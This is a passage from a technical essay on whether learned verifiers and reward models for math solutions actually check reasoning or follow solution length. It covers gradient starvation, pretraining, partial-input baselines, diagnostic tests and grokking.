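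The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the length of the rule plus its loss summed over the training examples. A simple rule is shorter but has a higher loss per example, so a complex rule that fits better gives a shorter total once there are enough examples for its lower loss to outweigh its extra length.

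In the two-feature model, the length rule leaves a loss on each pair equal to the entropy of *p*, and perfect checking leaves almost none. If checking took 10,000 more nats to describe than the length rule (an invented figure), its description length plus total loss would become the smaller of the two at about 20,000 pairs for *p* = 0.8 and about 50,000 for *p* = 0.95. At *p* = 1 it never would. Repeated passes over the same pairs don't count toward these numbers.

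Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but less reliable guide than its shape. Networks trained on small datasets used colour, while those trained on larger ones used shape. Across all the variations they tried, including some with a complex shortcut in place of a simple one, the dataset size at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size. But the features in these images were cleanly separate and the networks started untrained, so the result gives no estimate of how many pairs a real verifier would need.

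### Gradient starvation

The fall from 0.5 to 2*p*(1 − *p*) is a simple case of gradient starvation, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named. Frequent features use up the gradient that a network would need to learn rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under the logistic loss for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights.

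In the main demonstration, a small network had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. In one version no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. The shift corresponds to raising *p* from just below 1 to 1, where the easy feature classifies every training example correctly and leaves no errors to learn from.

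Starvation in this sense is defined by comparing finished networks. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues didn't show the gradients shrinking during training. It also cites findings that methods which don't use gradients favour simple solutions too, possibly because simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. People seem to learn in a similar order. In an experiment in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants learning a rule with exceptions moved to the full solution in 30.4% of cases when they were already following the plain rule, compared with 11.5% when they were using any other strategy. Starvation is therefore probably one of several causes.

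Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured gradients during training. They gave small transformers lists of five whole numbers and asked whether the sum was odd or even. This task is an extreme case of a computation that helps only when complete, because in a random list the sum of any four numbers doesn't help predict whether the total is odd. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it matched the label on 50%, 70% or 90% of training examples. At 90%, accuracy first rose to nearly 100% on examples where the shortcut held and fell towards zero on the exceptions.

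In the smallest network, the average gradient from the exceptions at the end of training was 1.00, 2.37 and 8.84 times the average gradient from the other examples. In the two-feature model, this ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1, 2.33 and 9. The match supports the model less than it seems to, because the total gradients from the two groups must cancel whenever training settles, and that alone fixes the ratio of their averages.

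Starvation doesn't predict how the larger networks behaved. With two layers and two attention heads (units that combine information from different positions), none of 30 networks learned the true rule when the shortcut held half the time, but 23 of 30 did when it held 90% of the time. In the two-feature model, the true rule has the most gradient left when the shortcut holds half the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has fully learned the shortcut, ordinary examples contribute little gradient, so most of it comes from the exceptions. The smallest networks showed the reverse pattern, with 10 of 30 learning the true rule when the shortcut held half the time and none when it held 90% of the time. The size of the remaining gradient therefore doesn't determine what happens after a network has learned the shortcut.

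### What pretraining changes

Most of these networks started from random weights, whereas a verifier usually starts from a language model trained on a great deal of arithmetic, which may be able to check a solution before it is trained to do so. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the intermediate answers of reasoning models were correct. The probe was highly accurate, in some cases before the model had finished writing the answer. A probe learns from correctness labels just as a verifier does, so it could be picking up a cue such as length. But if the activations do encode whether an answer is correct, training wouldn't have to build checking from nothing, and the sixty-fold advantage of length in the example above would shrink or disappear.

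Pretraining changes which feature a network prefers, but changing the preference takes far more text than teaching the network to represent the feature. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentence classification tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted every label. One task could be solved by the form of the main verb or by whether "the" came before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features predicted different labels.

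Most of the models could learn either feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels. When both fitted the labels, the models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the published model often used grammar, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time. The 1-billion-word models switched to grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface feature, and models with 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word models never switched completely.

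One of the surface features was whether a single sentence had more than a certain number of words. The models showed little preference for it, even with no exceptions in the data, so length is not always the easiest cue for a pretrained model. But a difference of hundreds of tokens between two solutions may be more obvious to a network than whether one sentence exceeds a word count.

Other studies found broadly similar results. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature: how easily it can be extracted after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar preference in reinforcement learning. For models that answer questions about a text, *Think Twice* (2023) reports that larger models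 with more pretraining usually relied less on shortcuts, with a few clear exceptions. In the compression theory, pretraining has already supplied part of the description of the complex rule, so fewer examples are needed to justify adding the rest.

### Why a scoring head can still follow length

A scoring verifier usually has a scoring head, a small new layer that turns the language model's last internal state into one number. The model has to finish any checking in a single pass over the text, before the head produces the score. But a model often has to write a check out to complete it, as the generative verifier did when it worked out the price of the two streaming services. A model that can check a candidate by writing several hundred tokens may not have the result ready when it only reads to the end of the candidate, whereas the candidate's length is always available by then.

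*CoVerRL* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to verify by reinforcement learning, with and without the ability to reason at length before its verdict. Without it, the model's output shrank within 100 training steps from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and its verdicts were clearly less accurate. The comparison doesn't show which cues the short verdicts depended on. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found a related effect in models that solve problems. When only the final answer earned a reward, allowing longer reasoning during training kept improving accuracy on unfamiliar types of problem after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. In their theory, part of this comes from weaker reliance on shortcuts.

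Fine-tuning can also make a model rely on features that the pretrained model didn't. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a dataset collected for one task also contains incidental properties, which a model trained on that data can start to rely on.

The reward model of Wang and colleagues shows how strongly a capable model can depend on a simple cue. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using the same pairwise loss as the two-feature model. They then tested it on a benchmark with short, detailed and formatted versions of each answer. It preferred the better answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was also more elaborate, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the worse answer was more elaborate. A model that ignored style would have scored about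 the same in all three cases. Reweighting the same training pairs raised accuracy in the hardest case to 56.6%, so Gemma was capable of more than the original result. The labels were preferences across chat, code, mathematics and safety, and the cue favoured longer answers, so this is evidence about fine-tuning in general rather than the length rule itself.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested models trained to judge mathematical solutions. When they used one of these, a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, to pick the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5%, against 64.4% for the generator alone. When they showed the reward model the solutions without the problem, accuracy was still 66.1%. Changing the numbers in the problem altered the scores considerably, so the model did compare problem and solution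 when it had both. But most of its small gain over the generator must have come from the solutions alone, through their arithmetic, their style or what they repeated of the problem. A Countdown verifier limited to the same information could detect the error in 16 × 3 = 45, but could not detect that candidate D's 52 missed the target.

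## Testing whether a verifier checks or follows length

The small reward model of Xu and colleagues kept nearly all of its gain without the problem in its input, but that result doesn't show whether it was checking arithmetic or responding to style. Five tests can help distinguish the two. The first three need only the candidates, their correctness labels and the verifier's scores, which most selection experiments already store. The last two require running the verifier again on altered inputs. The table shows the result each test would give for a pure length rule and for a perfect checker. Most real verifiers will fall between these extremes.

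| Test, on mixed prompts | Pure length rule | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Compare selection accuracy with trivial selectors | Same as picking the shortest | 100% |
| Count how often the verifier picks the shortest candidate | Always | Only when the shortest is correct, and not always then |
| Score only the problems where the shortest candidate is wrong | 0% | 100% |
| Hide the problem, or replace it with another | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
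| Pad a correct solution, or put an error in it at equal length | Padding lowers the score, the error doesn't | The error lowers the score, padding doesn't |

### Comparing with trivial selectors

A trivial selector picks a candidate solution without checking its reasoning. The usual ones pick a candidate at random, the shortest, the longest, one with the most common final answer, or the one the generator gave the highest probability.

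Korman's results show why a verifier should be compared with more than one baseline. On the mixed Countdown prompts, majority voting was right 75.3% of the time, choosing the shortest candidate 86.9% and the verifier 96.9%. If voting were the only baseline, a verifier that just picked the shortest candidate would beat it by almost 12 points. On GSM8K, voting (75.4%) was a stronger baseline than choosing the shortest candidate (69.9%), and the verifier reached 76.5%. Choosing by the generator's confidence did about as well as voting on Countdown (75.7%) and no better than random choice on GSM8K (63.1%).

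Korman also reports results for the 1,387 Countdown prompts on which correct candidates were in the minority. Random choice was right on 19.6% of these, voting on 38.8% and the verifier on 92.9%. Always choosing the shortest candidate would also have beaten voting. The shortest candidate was wrong on only about 456 Countdown prompts altogether, so even if all of them were in this group, it was right on at least 67% of the group. (This is a calculation from the published figures, which don't include a separate result for the shortest candidate.) The verifier's lead over voting therefore doesn't by itself show that it was checking, even though it often had to reject the generator's most common answer.

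The longest candidate belongs on the list because the link between length and correctness can reverse, even within one benchmark. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied the related problem of detecting when an AI agent has failed at a customer-service task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, transcript length scored 0.740 at separating failed from successful runs on airline tasks, where failed runs were longer. It scored 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. A language model that judged the same runs scored 0.433 overall, against 0.640 for length.

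They also tested monitors that name the step at which a run went wrong. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data. They picked the best of several simple rules on a random half of the runs and scored it on the other half, to avoid overstating the baseline's accuracy. The same precaution makes sense for verifiers, because the lead of the best of five trivial selectors on one set of problems will be partly due to luck.

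Formatting can also reveal the label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the preferred solutions put the answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A program that only looked for the box would do well. The order in which a data set stores its candidates can also reveal the label. On one set of proofs in the formal language Lean, the order alone was enough for a perfect score.

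No one can list every such cue beforehand, so a small classifier trained on surface features is a useful addition. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built one for judges that read the log of an agent's run and name the faulty step. Their classifier used only word frequencies and scored each step separately, so it couldn't detect contradictions between steps. On 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, it found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found it in 58.8% of runs. Two small language models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. Because the classifier made no mistakes, accuracy can't show whether the fine-tuned judges did anything more than it did.

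### How often the verifier picks the shortest candidate

Two selectors can have the same accuracy and still choose different candidates on almost every problem, so the next step is to count how often the verifier chooses the shortest candidate.

A length rule always picks the shortest candidate. How often a checker picks it depends on how many candidates are correct, which averages about 18 of 32 on Korman's Countdown prompts. A checker that scored 18 correct candidates equally and broke the tie at random would pick the shortest candidate one time in 18 when that candidate was correct, and never when it was wrong. If a verifier picked the shortest candidate 80% of the time, that result would be hard to explain without length or something closely tied to it.

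A high overlap with the shortest candidates doesn't prove that the verifier ignores correctness. A process reward model that multiplies its step probabilities will favour a short correct solution over a long correct one, even if it judges every step well. Calculating the overlap separately for problems where the shortest candidate is correct and problems where it's wrong helps distinguish a checker from a length rule. A checker with a mild preference for brevity will pick the shortest candidate often in the first group and rarely in the second, while a length rule will pick it equally often in both.

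Korman doesn't report how often the verifier picks the shortest candidate, but the published accuracies set an upper limit. Two selectors that choose the same candidate are both right or both wrong, so the share of problems on which they agree can't exceed one minus the difference in their accuracies. The limit is 90% on Countdown and 93% on GSM8K. On Countdown, the actual share could be anywhere from near zero to that limit. The verifier's score is an average per token, so extra tokens don't automatically lower it, but reasoning from a failed search could be both longer and less probable per token.

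A low overlap rules out the rule of always picking the shortest candidate, but not a looser length rule. Korman also tested a selector that draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first whose reasoning is below a length limit. It drew about eight candidates on average and was right on 88.8% of Countdown prompts, compared with 86.9% for picking the shortest of all 32. The very shortest candidates seem to be slightly less reliable than other short ones. A verifier that had learned this would still be following length, even though it would seldom pick the shortest candidate. Recording where the chosen candidate ranks by length, from 1 to 32, would reveal such a rule.

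### Accuracy where the shortest candidate is wrong

On problems where the shortest candidate is wrong, the length rule has zero accuracy by definition. Anyone with the stored scores can calculate the verifier's accuracy on these problems. Xu and Gao call the equivalent figure for their judges "residual accuracy."

Even when a paper gives only total accuracies, we can calculate a minimum for the verifier's accuracy on problems where the shortest candidate is wrong. Let *v* be the verifier's accuracy and *s* the accuracy of always picking the shortest candidate. Let *G* be the share of problems where the verifier is right and the shortest candidate is wrong, and *L* the share where the reverse holds. Problems where both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so *v* − *s* = *G* − *L*. Since *L* can't be negative, *G* is at least *v* − *s*. The shortest candidate is wrong on a share 1 − *s*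 of the problems, so the verifier's accuracy on them is *G*/(1 − *s*), which is at least (*v* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

The next table applies this to Korman's figures. The accuracies come from the paper, and the rest is a calculation from them.

| | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts | 3,483 | 472 |
| Shortest candidate wrong | about 456 | about 142 |
| Verifier wrong | about 108 | about 111 |
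| Verifier right where the shortest is wrong, at least | 348 of 456 (76%) | 31 of 142 (22%) |
| Verifier right where the shortest is wrong, at most | 100% | 100% |

Even if all 108 of the verifier's mistakes on Countdown fell on problems where the shortest candidate fails, it would still be right on 76% of those problems, while a pure length rule would get none of them right. The same calculation for the stronger rule, which adds a length limit, gives at least 72%. On GSM8K the minimum is only 22%, so total accuracy leaves open whether the verifier checks solutions there. Total accuracy would have to reach 93.5% on Countdown and 85% on GSM8K to guarantee that a verifier is right on at least half of the problems where the shortest candidate fails.

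Korman compared the verifier with the length rule at several average numbers of draws and found the verifier 6 to 13 points ahead on Countdown each time. Korman concluded that the advantage is "not a length artifact". The minimum of 76% supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how the verifier gets the other 87% of problems right, where length and checking both lead to a correct candidate. It also doesn't rule out that the verifier combines length with some other surface cue.

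Evaluations need to report both gains, which are problems only the verifier got right, and losses, which are problems only the simple rule got right. On GSM8K the verifier was right on 31 more problems than the shortest candidate. That could mean 31 gains and no losses, or 142 gains and 111 losses. In the second case, the verifier would be right on every problem where the shortest candidate was wrong, but on only two thirds of the others. One might expect this pattern from a verifier that avoids short solutions. Xu and Gao found a milder case in 168 runs of a video-analysis agent. GPT-4.1 identified 27 of the 45 faulty steps that a rule of always naming the last step missed, but it missed 39 that the rule got right, so it was 7.1 points worse overall.

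Difficulty also complicates the result. If length were unrelated to correctness, the shortest of 32 candidates would be wrong seven times as often on a problem with 4 correct candidates as on one with 28. Problems where the shortest candidate is wrong therefore tend to have fewer correct candidates, and even a verifier whose mistakes have nothing to do with length will do worse on them. A fair comparison pairs each of these problems with one that has the same number of correct candidates but whose shortest candidate is correct. If the verifier does much worse on the problems where the shortest candidate is wrong, length is a likely reason.

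The test also needs enough cases where the shortest candidate is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, 500 mixed prompts contain only 25 such cases. In Xu and Gao's text-game runs, one simple rule failed on only one of 311 runs. When a rule fails this rarely, the tester has to construct failures by editing candidates.

### Hiding or replacing the problem

A verifier needs the problem to check whether a solution is correct, but not to judge its length. If it selects solutions just as well without the problem, it can't be checking them against the problem.

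The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Paid workers had written the hypotheses to fit given labels and had developed habits, such as using "not" or "nobody" for a contradiction. Length was also a cue, as hypotheses that followed from the premise tended to be short, possibly because workers often made them by deleting words from it, while neutral ones tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models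 that read both sentences, and the best scored 86.5% overall but only 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued that the label should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Researchers now call a classifier that sees only part of the input a partial-input baseline, and later work showed that people can misread its results in two ways.

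A baseline that fails doesn't prove that the data are free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made a version of SNLI in which each premise was just the label, written as a word. Each hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label, so a hypothesis-only classifier could do no better than chance, even though anyone could solve the dataset by reading the premise. On the real SNLI, they also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had been missing.

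A verifier can lose accuracy when the problem is hidden even if it only follows a shortcut. In Countdown, the rule "the last number matches the target" depends on the target, which is given in the problem. Hiding the problem would disable this rule, and the drop in accuracy would make the verifier look as if it had been checking.

The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that a model uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the complete SNLI examples gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when a neutral pair became one in which the hypothesis followed from the premise. A model that mostly counted words and short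 phrases was right on 16%. The first model had evidently learned to use the premise, though it could have reached about 70% on the original test without it.

There are two versions of this test for a verifier. One trains a new verifier on solutions without their problems, to measure how well the solutions alone predict correctness. The other hides the problem from an already trained verifier to measure how much it depends on the problem, though this input will be unlike anything it saw in training. The first version is worth running even though models write the candidate solutions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only part of the input also do well on examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's text transferred better to other models' text than to SNLI, so different models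 may produce some of the same telltale patterns.

Xu and colleagues ran the second version on several reward models and also gave them the wrong problem. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model choosing among eight solutions from a small Llama model. The figures are percentages of all problems, not only mixed prompts.

| What the reward model sees | GSM8K | Average of four benchmarks |
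|---|---|---|
| No selection, generator alone | 54.0 | 24.8 |
| Solution and its problem | 74.7 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 68.6 | 32.2 |
| Solution and a different problem | 53.8 | 24.0 |

The reward model kept about 70% of its gain when it was given solutions without the problem. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that such models score solutions on coherence rather than on whether they answer the question. That is possible, but a solution to a word problem usually repeats most of the problem's numbers, so the reward model may still have been able to check much of the solution.

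The last row is more informative about length. A length rule would select equally well whatever problem came with the solutions, but here the entire gain disappeared, so this reward model was not following a pure length rule, at least when it could see a problem. A checker would also lose the gain, because every candidate is wrong when paired with a different problem and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. A model that only looked for the problem's numbers in the solution would lose it too, so the result is evidence against a pure length rule but doesn't prove that the model was checking.

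The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model is harder to interpret because its original gain was only two points. When given the wrong problem, the model still reached an average accuracy of 65.4%, keeping about half of that gain.

In Countdown, the test is more informative if one sorts the wrong candidates by type of error. A verifier that checks solutions but isn't shown the problem should no longer be able to reject those that miss the target, though it should still reject those with false arithmetic. A verifier that follows length would reject both kinds as often as before.

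### Padding a solution and changing one step

The most direct test applies the two conditions in the definition of checking. A tester pads a correct solution, separately introduces an error into the original without changing its length, and compares how much each edit changes the score. The solution's rank among the other candidates also matters, because a small drop in score may not change which solution is selected.

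Candidate B for Countdown is 6 × 10 = 60; 5 × 3 = 15; 60 − 15 = 45. Each of these edits makes the solution wrong without changing its length.

| Original step | Edited step | What is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 + 3 = 15 | The arithmetic is false |
| 5 × 3 = 15 | 8 + 7 = 15 | The problem supplies neither 8 nor 7 |
| 60 − 15 = 45 | 60 + 15 = 75 | The result misses the target |

A verifier may catch one kind of error and overlook another, so it's better to report results for each kind separately. The second kind is close to a mistake that generators make. Korman prints a failed attempt to make 244 from 75, 7, 7 and 4. The expression, 75 × 4 − (7 × 7 + 7), does equal 244 but uses three sevens when only two are available. It was the shortest of 32 attempts, all of them wrong, and a verifier that relied only on length or only on the final number would have accepted it.

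The edits in the table also keep the numbers consistent from one step to the next. If the middle step became 5 × 3 = 12, the last step would still subtract 15, which would no longer appear in any earlier step. A verifier could detect that mismatch without doing any multiplication, so the test would overstate how well it checks solutions.

Editing the problem instead of the solution avoids this difficulty. If the target changes from 45 to 46, candidate B becomes wrong although its text stays the same, so neither its length nor any trace of editing can explain a lower score. Xu and colleagues similarly replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems, and the small process reward model's scores changed more than when they removed the problem or swapped it for another. However, they measured only the size of the change, not whether correct solutions lost points.

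When a test pads solutions, the direction of the score change matters as much as its size. *CoLD* lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions by duplicating them or having a language model reword them, without changing their meaning. The process reward model under test gave the longer steps higher scores, the opposite of what a preference for shorter solutions predicts. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested made the opposite error, penalising longer correct solutions.

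A large effect in a padding test may matter little for ordinary selection, where candidates differ much less in length. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from their five reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length among candidates for the same GSM8K problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of choosing among 64 candidates rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Padding within the natural range of lengths gives a better estimate of the harm to selection with the current generator, and heavier padding shows what could go wrong with a wordier one. A model asked to expand a solution can introduce mistakes, so the longer version should be checked for correctness too.

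Xu and Gao give the most complete example of such an experiment, though with a cue other than length. In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step, an accident of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. Xu and Gao removed this cue by filling the later steps with relevant reasoning, and left each error where it was. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, lost 4.2 and 9.0 points. The fine-tuned judges, which had scored almost 100%, lost far more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 97.7 and 99.0 points in two training runs, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 35.7 and 30.9. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points from the same added text, so its dependence on the cue came from training on the benchmark's labels.

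In that experiment, after the reasoning's end point moved, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' previous answers moved to the new end point. Their accuracy still collapsed, because they incorrectly named other steps. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have wrongly suggested that the judges hardly used it. Likewise, a verifier may stop choosing a padded correct solution without switching to the shortest candidate, so a padding test should record selection accuracy as well as the length of the chosen candidate.

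Control edits help rule out other explanations. Xu and Gao added a neutral sentence to every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning where it was, and the fine-tuned judges lost no accuracy. Rewording the faulty step did not lower their accuracy either. For a length test, the matching controls are rewording a correct solution without lengthening it, and padding wrong candidates as well as correct ones. If any rewording lowers the score, the verifier is reacting to unfamiliar text, not length.

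An engineer can use these edits to test selection by padding every correct candidate on a mixed prompt until it is longer than all the wrong ones. A rule that picks the shortest candidate then has 0% accuracy, while a perfect checker stays at 100%. This works even if the shortest candidate was almost always right originally, because the padding creates the missing cases where it is wrong. The test covers only the cues that someone thought to change, and Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list them all. But the edited candidates don't depend on the verifier, so an engineer can score the same set at every training checkpoint and see whether the verifier's reliance on length declines.

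## Whether longer training turns the rule into checking

A verifier that follows the length rule early in training may later stop following it. Neural networks sometimes fit their training data in a way that generalises poorly, make no visible progress for a long time, and then improve sharply on new data. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) defines this pattern, called grokking, as generalisation that happens long after training has stagnated. An engineer whose verifier selects no better than the length rule has to decide whether to wait for such an improvement or change something. The decision depends mainly on how many exceptions to the rule the training data contain and whether the verifier can memorise them.

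### Grokking in modular addition

Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022. They trained two-layer transformers on small arithmetic tasks and found that accuracy on unseen examples often jumped long after accuracy on the training examples had reached 100%. Later work has often used modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113), and there are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A network can memorize the answers for the pairs it is trained on, but that doesn't help with the other pairs, so its accuracy on those shows whether it has learned to add.

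Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800. It soon got all of these right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds:

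1. It turns each input number into an angle on a circle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. The number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number.
2. It combines the two angles with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the angle of the sum, and going round the circle takes care of the wrap-around.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of *c*. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
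4. It does this for five values of *k* and adds up the cosines. A wrong answer may come close to 1 for one value of *k*, but not for all five.

To confirm this, they removed the five frequencies from the network's computation, and accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved accuracy.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. The network first memorised the training pairs. It then gradually built the addition circuit, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. In a final phase, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

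In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed a reason why networks replace stored answers with a circuit that computes them. The circuit takes longer to learn, but it needs smaller weights to give equally confident outputs, so weight decay eventually favours it. Storing answers also takes larger weights with every added training example, while the circuit's weights stay the same size. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the circuit, and the network should never generalise. The account also explains "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution loses it after further training on too little data.

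### What sets the length of the delay

More training data usually shortens the delay. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a simplified model that adds numbers from 0 to 9. When the training data included fewer than about 40% of the possible pairs, it usually didn't determine a representation that also worked for the remaining pairs. Above that threshold, the model generalised sooner with more data. They also found that better settings for the learning rate and weight decay could remove the delay, so a long delay can be the result of poor settings.

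In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) estimate that networks need to train on about 25% of the pairs to generalise on modular addition. With 20%, their networks had not generalised after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. They then trained a network on the same 20% to imitate the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. This network generalised quickly, so the earlier ones had failed because their training signal held too little information, not because they had trained for too few steps.

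Model size affects the delay because large networks memorise faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and to memorise an equal amount of random labels. The smallest networks that could learn the task generalised without any delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the data. Larger ones memorised first and generalised later. The size at which the delay became consistent correlated with the size at which memorising became faster than learning the task, though with a systematic offset. On the largest data sets tested, every model size had at least one run out of ten without a delay.

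Longer training doesn't always move a network from memorising answers to working them out. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction and left out the four expressions that combine 5 and 7. A network with 1,460 parameters solved all four. Networks with 5,260 parameters or more solved none, although they got everything else right. The largest, with 10.6 million parameters, still failed after 1.5 million iterations, fifty times the normal run. Four expressions are a very small test, though, and even the smallest network got 0% of additions right when the inputs went up to 19.

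The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) found that transformers generalised in all but one run with a weight decay of 1.0, but did not generalise within 25,000 steps with 0.1 or 0.3. A simpler network in the same paper generalised after about 13,000 steps whether weight decay was 0 or 0.1. Singh and colleagues saw networks generalise while their weights grew, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on smaller weights.

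Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a model in which a delay appears without weight decay. Each input has a core feature, which always gives the right label but has a small amplitude ε, and many nuisance features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, chance correlations let the network explain about 90% of the variation in the training labels, and it learns them quickly because the nuisance features are large. The weight on the core feature then grows at a rate proportional to ε, to its own current size and to the share *q* of the variation that the nuisance features leave unexplained. The delay is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(ε*q*). A weight decay of ε*q* or more stops the growth, and with ε = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1 that threshold is 0.001.

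Solution length also predicts correctness on new problems, so it is not a nuisance feature in this sense. But like a nuisance feature, it could slow the verifier's learning to check through gradient starvation.

Even with identical settings, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising varies widely. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all fitted their training data within 250 steps, but those that generalised did so between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, points out that most reports of grokking come from single training runs.

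### How exceptions change what a verifier can learn

In modular addition, the network's first solution is useless on unseen pairs, but a verifier's first solution, the length rule, can work on most unseen problems, as it does in Countdown. Training and test accuracy may therefore agree, and an engineer comparing them wouldn't see that the verifier isn't checking. What longer training can do then depends on the problems where the rule fails.

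| Training pairs | Training loss after the verifier learns the length rule | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Falls towards zero | The labels give no reason to change |
| Some exceptions, with the same pairs repeated | Falls towards zero as the verifier memorises the exceptions | Checking may replace the memorised exceptions, as in grokking |
| Some exceptions, with new problems at every step | Stays well above zero | Checking can grow, but slowly at first |

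Once training has fitted length, the gradient on checking is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the shorter candidate is always correct. The crescent experiment of Pezeshki and colleagues also had no exceptions, and longer training made no difference there.

The closest precedent suggests that a verifier could still change late in training. Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained to turn statements into questions switched from using word order to using sentence structure long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off. To make a question from "The dog can swim", a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules give "Can the dog swim?" The rules differ on "The dog that is barking can swim", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The networks switched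 to sentence structure even though the training questions fitted both rules.

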